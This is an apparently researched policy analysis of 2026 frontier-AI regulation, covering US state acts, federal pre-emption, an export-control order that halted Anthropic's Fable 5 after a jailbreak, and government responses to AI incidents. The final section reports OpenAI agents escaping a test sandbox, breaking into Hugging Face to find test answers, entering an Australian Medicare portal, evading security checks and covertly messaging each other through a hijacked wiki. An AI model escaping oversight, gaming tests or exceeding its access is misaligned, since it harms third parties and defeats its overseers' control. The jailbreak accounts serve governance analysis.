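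Developers would not have to report many alarming incidents. If spies stole a model's weights, the developer would have to report the theft only if it resulted in death or injury or met one of the other definitions. If a model broke into another company's network and caused $10 million of damage, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the model had also deceived the developer or injured someone.

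The states also differ in their powers to share reports. California and Illinois can pass them to their own governments and to the federal government. New York's office can send them to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include another state and perhaps a foreign regulator. These differences could matter more than the duplicate paperwork, because an Illinois authority might learn something that officials in Brussels urgently need and have no clear power under the state's act to send it to them.

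### Accepting compliance with another law

All three acts let a developer satisfy some of its duties by following a federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that addresses catastrophic risk and has reporting rules at least substantially equivalent to the state's. If a developer tells the office that it intends to follow the designated standard, the state treats the developer as complying for as long as it does so.

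A state can make a voluntary federal standard binding on companies that opt into it. Suppose a federal agency publishes voluntary guidance asking developers to report incidents within 48 hours, and California designates it as an alternative to the state's usual 15-day deadline. A large developer opts into the guidance but reports an incident to the agency after five days. It has broken no binding federal rule, but California law makes failure to meet the chosen federal standard a state violation, so the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million.

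This recognition is one-sided, because California would accept reports made to the federal agency, but the agency would not have to accept reports made to California or even agree to the arrangement. The state also keeps control, because it must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer meets California's conditions. One-sided recognition is quick because nobody has to negotiate an agreement, but a developer gets relief from all three states only if each separately designates the same standard.

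The three clauses are not equally generous:

| State | What a federal standard can replace | Important condition |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | The federal standard need not require a report to the state |
| New York | Incident reporting | The developer must send the state copies of its federal reports at the same time |
| Illinois | The whole act | The federal standard must also require equivalent independent audits |

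New York's version seems the best designed for incident reporting, since the state still learns what happened. In California, a developer could report only to the federal government, and state officials would depend on federal officials to tell them. Illinois makes the largest concession but attaches the most demanding conditions, which no federal standard appears to meet at present.

California also defers to federal law in smaller ways. Its act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must align them with any federal definition where doing so is consistent with the act's purposes.

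None of the three acts lets a developer comply by following another state's law or the EU's rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would have allowed both. A developer with a suitable safety protocol could have complied by agreeing to be bound by the EU's code or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. A developer could also have complied by following another state's substantially similar framework.

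In return, the bill would have protected the developer from liability for mass casualties or billion-dollar damage that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly. Accepting several regimes at once, as the bill would have done, is dangerous because a company can choose the least demanding one and still receive the full legal benefit. The act the governor signed in July has neither the liability shield nor the wider recognition.

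### California's rules for auditors

Illinois requires audits but has no system for approving auditors. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors, but the state does not require frontier developers to hire one.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They can charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates, but their payment cannot depend on the outcome. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to use one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit done to the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

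Under an earlier, more ambitious version of the bill, private bodies approved by the state would have certified models as safe, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's versions. A developer sued for injury or damage caused by a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. Legislators removed this presumption, which took away much of a developer's reason to seek an assessment. It also removed a serious temptation for certifiers, who could have attracted customers by being lenient because a certificate would have been worth a lot of money in court.

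The companion bill, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), requires anyone who conducts a covered AI audit from 1 January 2029 to register with the state first. SB 813 defines such an audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. AB 1405 also bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have protected better against auditors who hope to be hired.

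Both bills recognize some licensing or auditing done under other rules. AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its requirements if they meet certain conditions, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits prepared for substantially similar requirements. California might be able to reuse an Illinois audit, though SB 813 does not mention Illinois and the audit would still have to meet California's criteria.

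Independence is difficult even without a job offer or a success fee. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of SB 813's author, Senator Jerry McNerney. It also relied on a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. The case shows that an outside investigator may be unable to afford the work without help from the company it is investigating, though it does not show that METR's findings were wrong.

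### One national rule or fifty

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can pre-empt state AI laws by saying so in a statute. Courts can also find pre-emption where a company cannot obey both federal and state law. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

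President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked for a draft law that would pre-empt conflicting state rules.

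An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the state law is invalid. It could argue that a state is unconstitutionally regulating business nationwide, but this would be difficult because in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, most of which lived in other states. A free-speech challenge might be more promising, because the AI acts mainly require companies to publish information.

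The order did not stop the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, on 19 December, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously.

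The best argument for pre-emption is that frontier models are used, and pose risks, nationwide. A developer cannot easily train one version for Ohio and another for Oregon, so a state with strict rules could effectively impose them on people who never voted for its legislature. Federal agencies also have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that a state emergency office lacks. And if every state had its own reporting law, a company would have to report an incident like the one in March to fifty offices, each of which would decide whether it had responded properly.

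States can hardly reject this reasoning outright, because they apply it to their own cities. Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models to the state. California overrides local rules adopted in 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

The burden of complying with the three state laws is currently modest, because a developer can write one safety framework for all three and reuse most of each incident report. Levi and colleagues call the laws a "patchwork", while Crowell & Moring see a "de facto national framework". The second description seems more accurate for now, but that could change quickly if one state required retraining or banned a model that another allowed.

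Maldonado makes a more specific case for federal action in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She argues that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis and will soon cover far more models than lawmakers intended. She cites projections by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would address the main weakness of the state triggers, but Congress could adopt it without abolishing the state acts.

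The states' best argument is that they are the only American legislatures to have passed binding rules. If Congress pre-empted their laws without replacing them, developers would again be bound only by promises they could abandon. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker told the Daily Herald that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but that many were "captive to special interests". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states in the absence of a federal framework. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office described Washington as "unable or unwilling" to act.

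States can also try different rules and copy what works. New York requires companies to report incidents within three days, rather than California's 15, and Illinois added audits. Under a single federal law, any mistakes in such details would remain until Congress amended it.

On balance, the case for a single federal rule supports passing one but does little to justify removing the state acts before it exists. A federal law could also set a minimum standard and let states go further. Developers' strongest objection would then be to additional state rules that require changes to the model itself, since filing an extra form takes them little work.

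The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, is one of several proposals for Congress to choose from. According to Maldonado, it uses the same definition of a frontier model as the states, but Congress has not passed it. A shared definition would not by itself pre-empt state laws. Pre-emption depends on what else a federal law says about state rules.

Other bipartisan proposals are much more demanding than the state acts. According to Tam, they include independent audits, incident reporting, evaluations before release, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme before release. A company that released one without taking part would face a fine of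 at least $1 million a day. None of these bills has become law.

The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 did not immediately change this. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, two days after the New York and Illinois acts take effect. Any bill that the old Congress leaves unfinished lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Until a bill passes, developers must follow the state acts unless a court blocks them.

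### The White House Accord and the law on deception

The federal government has meanwhile relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported that month, but it has no legal force of its own.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes four commitments in the Accord. Each company must have "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and an internal team with the authority to apply them. It must hire an external auditor to check both. An independent committee of its board must oversee the team and review the auditor's reports. The Accord lets the companies set the capability thresholds, as the state acts do.

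The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could still punish a company for breaking its promise. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. Suppose a developer advertises that an independent auditor checks its controls every year, and a hospital chooses its model partly for that reason. If it has secretly cancelled the audits, the FTC could argue that the developer deceived the hospital.

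The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order that forbids the company to repeat the conduct, and can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises, and the FTC finalised the order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order. FTC enforcement is therefore a serious threat to a company that keeps breaking its word, but it can take years to have any effect.

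Deception law also works much better for specific promises than for vague ones. The FTC could easily prove that a company had no auditor, but it would struggle to prove that its controls were not "robust". A company could also openly withdraw a promise before breaking it, and a company that never made the promise would have deceived nobody. The Cato Institute raises this last problem about new developers, who could become important without signing the Accord.

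State law might add a little pressure. All three acts prohibit materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A state attorney general could therefore seek a fine over a false claim of compliance with the Accord without waiting for the FTC, which is conducting its own investigation of AI laboratories. But the Accord probably could not serve as an equivalent federal standard under the state acts, because none of its four commitments covers incident reporting.

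The Cato Institute approves of the Accord's flexibility but criticises it for not addressing the government's powers. The Accord does not specify who decides whether controls are robust, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. It also does not rule out sanctions far more severe than a fine, such as the export controls that the government had already used against Anthropic's models.

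## The American order that stopped Claude Fable 5 worldwide

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models. By midnight, the models were unavailable worldwide. The department's power came from export controls, not from a law on AI. These controls govern what American companies may send abroad, and they cover goods, software and technical knowledge with military uses.

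### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which companies and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same ability, so preventing its misuse depended largely on the safeguards.

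Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. With the right prompts, the model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the finding. David Sacks, who used to lead AI policy at the White House, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

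Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Under the export-control statute, a wilful violation is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

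Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore switched both models off for everyone. The order was legally about exports and would have let Americans keep using Fable 5 despite the jailbreak, but in practice it worked as a product recall.

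Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement, and four days later he withdrew the controls on both models.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public with strong safeguards | Released to selected partners with fewer safeguards |
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national; Anthropic disables it for all users | The same |
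| 26 June | No change | No licence needed for listed US organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's foreign employees |
| 30 June | Controls withdrawn | Controls withdrawn |
| 1 July | Available worldwide, with an extra filter | Available to the listed US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic has not needed an export licence to give Mythos 5 to a foreign partner since 30 June. But on that day it said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access to other Glasswing members in the United States and abroad. Officials evidently kept some influence over who could have the model after the legal requirement ended.

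The withdrawal also came with conditions. In Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but its criticism seems fair.

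### The dispute over the jailbreak

Sacks described the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable. The letter itself cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter did not explain what the models would let those services do.

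Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had produced only routine defensive work. It later tested other models on the same material and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

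Anthropic's broader objection was to the standard for a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. But it argued that no developer can yet make a model that nobody can jailbreak, so recalling models over one narrow jailbreak "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

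These are Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published an evaluation to compare them with. If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could get the same help elsewhere. The government's best reply would be that the Amazon finding was a warning. Fable 5 had Mythos-level ability behind its safeguards, and Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. On this view, waiting until that happened would be too late. But that argument supports a rule covering every model with dangerous abilities behind a filter, and the government reportedly had no plans to control comparable models from other companies.

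The fix that ended the international ban was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that reads both requests and the model's answers, and says it blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The system sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Sending them there makes sense if the original behaviour was harmless, but very little if it was a cyber weapon.

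The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the testing body of the Commerce Department, which had stopped the model. CAISI researchers examined the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic says they found both sets extraordinarily strong.

Politics may have played a part. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and the two were fighting in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to the safety problem. Outsiders cannot tell which mattered more, partly because the department had published no standard for judging the decision.

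### How using a model can count as an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover knowledge as well as objects. If an American company shows controlled technical plans to a foreign engineer in Texas, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. The rule does not apply to sharing plans with citizens or permanent residents of the United States.

Normally, a company can look up whether its product needs a licence. But the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send one company a confidential "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The bureau has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented,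 since it covered every foreigner anywhere in the world.

A licence requirement bans an export unless the company describes it in an application and receives permission. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally review applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, testified that none of them had to approve the letter, S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Imposing a licence requirement can therefore involve fewer departments than granting a licence. Applying separately for each foreign customer would have been unworkable for a mass-market product.

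Whether any of this was lawful depends on what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possibilities:

- **The model's weights**, the numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run a copy. They are the easiest to treat as technology, but they stay on the company's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign staff.
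- **The model's answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyber weapon might qualify. But the letter named the two models, and it did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.
- **Access to the model.** This best fits the order, and it is the hardest to square with the bureau's past practice.

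In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau advised companies that using software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on the bureau's website when it sent the letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House of Representatives had also passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

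Commerce's best argument is probably that access lets foreign laboratories distil the model, which would leak the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison helps Anthropic, but perhaps less than it appears, because Anthropic itself has complained that foreign laboratories distil its models.

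The two provisions cited in the letter also give the order weak support. One concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, which does not obviously justify barring, for example, a Canadian accountant. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology. In a letter dated 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said this provision requires. Kessler later told a House committee that no interagency review was necessary.

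Anthropic had few ways to challenge the order. Under the export regulations, a company can generally appeal to the under secretary, but Kessler, who holds that post, works for Lutnick, who signed the letter. The restriction also stays in force during an appeal unless Kessler suspends it. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A challenger therefore has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable.

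Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order went beyond the export-control statute. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). No court ruled on the government's reading of the law, so the department can rely on it again.

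### Why the order worked abroad, and how governments reacted

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a port or a numbered crate. A hosted model has such a chokepoint, because every user depends on servers that the developer controls. The United States could threaten the company and its executives directly, and it got a worldwide shutdown in under seven hours without help from a foreign court or network operator. The European Commission took four months to go from its first information requests to a possible formal case.

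The European Union found that it had little say. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and that the EU lost access days later. The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but that power does not help a government that wants access restored.

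In June there were attempts at the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. The scheme would give allies more dependable access, though each would still need American approval. Chatham House expects it to increase fears elsewhere of a security gap between countries with access and those without. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, every organisation on his list was American.

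Foreign defenders lost a tool that finds flaws in their systems, while anyone who had a comparable model could keep looking for them. The order also covered foreign testers. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the published wording did not exempt the institute's staff. Chatham House argues that cutting off such institutes weakens the evidence countries would need in a shared crisis. This seems right, particularly when the dispute is about whether safeguards work.

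Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank in Washington, said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that users would expect future models from OpenAI and Google to carry the same risk of the government cutting off access. William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, writes in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls on night-vision equipment, satellites and encryption encouraged foreign buyers to find or develop alternatives. He expects the same with AI. He thinks loose controls fail as well, because the technology eventually reaches rivals, and he does not claim to have a solution.

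### Voluntary testing against a classified threshold

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to show new models to the government. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides by comparing the model's cyber abilities with a threshold based on classified tests. The order does not provide for a similar threshold for biological or chemical weapons.

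If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though many accounts say it counts back from the public release. If partners were due to receive a model on 1 March and the public on 1 April, government testers could have it from 30 January, about two months before the public. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

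The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Lutnick's letter did not legally contradict this, because the disclaimer covers only that section and the department used a different law. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know the bureau can restrict who gets a model if its developer skips the voluntary route.

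OpenAI's conduct suggests that other companies took notice of the order. On 26 June, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request and after showing officials what the models could do. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider release. The request came two weeks after another developer had lost its best product overnight, so OpenAI's cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary.

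CAISI's arrangements with developers predate the June order. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and feedback on safety. As announced, they set no capability limit and did not let the institute block a release. After the June order, Anthropic also promised earlier access to models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for government research.

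CAISI's role in the order is unclear. When members of Congress asked who had assessed the risk, Kessler said that the bureau relied on evaluations made elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He did not say which test Fable 5 had failed. The June letter stated no threshold, though its consequences were severe. Executive Order 14409 does provide for a threshold, but it does not require companies to do anything when a model crosses it.

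The most detailed public criteria come from the industry. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two. The scale could help officials decide when a failed safeguard is serious, but not how capable a model must be before it needs safeguards.

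Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could instead publish a control that specifies the technical parameters it is concerned about, using a category that export law reserves for new technologies. There are decent reasons to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn what officials fear. But the government could still publish the level of ability that triggers a licence.

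## The 2026 agent incidents and the authorities that responded

Fable 5 was already on sale when the Commerce Department acted. The incidents that alarmed governments later that summer happened while developers were testing their own models, including some available only internally.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an unreleased internal research model. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI then found that another of its agents had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, while researching medical spending in June. OpenAI agents had also occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and used it to pass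 messages to one another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The known damage was limited. Nobody was hurt, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent in the Medicare portal had reached patient records.

### The authorities and their powers

The table shows the situation in early December 2026. The entries for the FTC and the Senate rely on September reports by Reuters and Axios.

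| Authority | Legal basis | First notice | Action | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | AI Act | July, from both companies before they went public | Information requests, with further questions on 6 November | Replies under review; no public finding |
| Australian government | General executive powers; no AI statute | 10 September, by email to one agency | Taskforce and rapid review | 18 recommendations accepted; legislation planned for 2027 |
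| Australian Parliament | Power to hold inquiries | The prime minister's announcement in late September | Questioned OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 October | An apology from OpenAI |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Ban on unfair or deceptive business practices | Not public | Industry-wide investigation of AI laboratories | None public |
| US Senate | Power to investigate | Not public | Inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, opened by Senator Josh Hawley | None public |
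| US states | Attorneys general's investigative powers | Not public | 15 states told OpenAI to preserve documents; Alabama issued a subpoena | None public |

The European Commission had no power to enforce the AI Act until 2 August, and Europe's response seemed slow at first. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called the response "silence". OpenAI and Anthropic later handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

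American states concentrated on securing evidence. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's subpoena came weeks after the 15 states' demand. Preserving documents matters because the agents' logs are the best record of what happened, and OpenAI holds most of them.

California had the only state incident-reporting law in force, and it may not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. The law excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore seems to oversimplify when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

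In July, Arnold and Llerena still doubted that the breach met the law's conditions on deception and catastrophic risk. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies. California would still have to prove the increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest part.

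### How long it took to tell Australia

The Medicare breach is the best-documented test of whether a developer will notify a foreign government. On 23 November, after a senator's request, the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from them.

The agent entered the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, or 18 June in California. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of training and test runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the access in either time zone. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the widely repeated figure of 84 days, which counts from the Californian date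 of the access to the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI sent the message to a public mailbox for security tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. They saw it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Officials rated the incident low impact, and a ministerial briefing on 18 September said that it had no regulatory implications. The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until 19 September.

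Word of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had documented the breach by day 54 and sent the email 29 days later. The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. A reporting deadline could have shortened mainly the 29 days before the email. It would have done little about the first 54, because a company cannot report a breach it has not noticed.

Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, said that incident reports should be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report did not meet this standard, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. His criticism of its timing and destination is clearly fair, but OpenAI's email was more informative than he suggested. It described how the model got in and what it had read, and offered a briefing with supporting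 evidence.

OpenAI attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. At the parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

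Australian officials also had reasons to delay making the breach public. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. Delaying publication is reasonable while engineers are still fixing a flaw, so a duty to tell the affected government should be separate from a duty to tell the public. OpenAI's disclosure framework, published on 16 September, concerns publication and puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track".

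By October, OpenAI had changed its practice. Kwon said the company now monitored models in real time during training and would notify affected organisations before it fully understood an incident. It had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Real-time monitoring is probably the more valuable change, because it addresses the 54 days that a reporting deadline would not cover.

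### The deadlines that existed elsewhere

No Australian reporting deadline applied. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian Parliament that notification was currently at their discretion and that they would welcome a legal duty to notify. Other jurisdictions had set reporting deadlines, and the table shows when a report would have been due if each period had started on 12 August.

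| Rule | Time allowed | Report due | Why it would not have ensured notice to Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois acts | 72 hours | 15 August | Neither was in force |
| EU Code of Practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | The model was unreleased, and the report would go to the AI Office |
| California's act | 15 days | 27 August | No injury and no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI; the report would go to a state office |
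| Australian law | No deadline | No due date | Companies could choose whether to notify |

The EU's five-day reporting deadline is the closest match, though lawyers could dispute whether reading non-public statistics and file names was "serious". If the deadline applied, the Commission would have received a report 24 days before Australia received its email, but Australian officials might still have learned nothing.

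Under each of these rules, information goes to the authority that enforces the rule, and nobody has a duty to tell the foreign organisation whose system the agent entered. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with other countries if they have made confidentiality agreements. The Commission could use this provision to inform the Australian government, but an agreement would have to be in place first, and the Commission would decide whether to share. Ordinary data-breach laws don't solve the problem either, because they generally require the hacked organisation to notify others, and here that organisation did not know about the breach.

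On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and said that companies would have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents. The review had recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the review reached its conclusions.

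The length of the reporting period is undecided, but companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Such protection would partly address a concern that badly designed rules could discourage companies from volunteering information, which the commentator Laseter raises in Darden School of Business' *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). The protection would need limits, because otherwise a company could run careless tests and escape punishment by reporting each accident on time.

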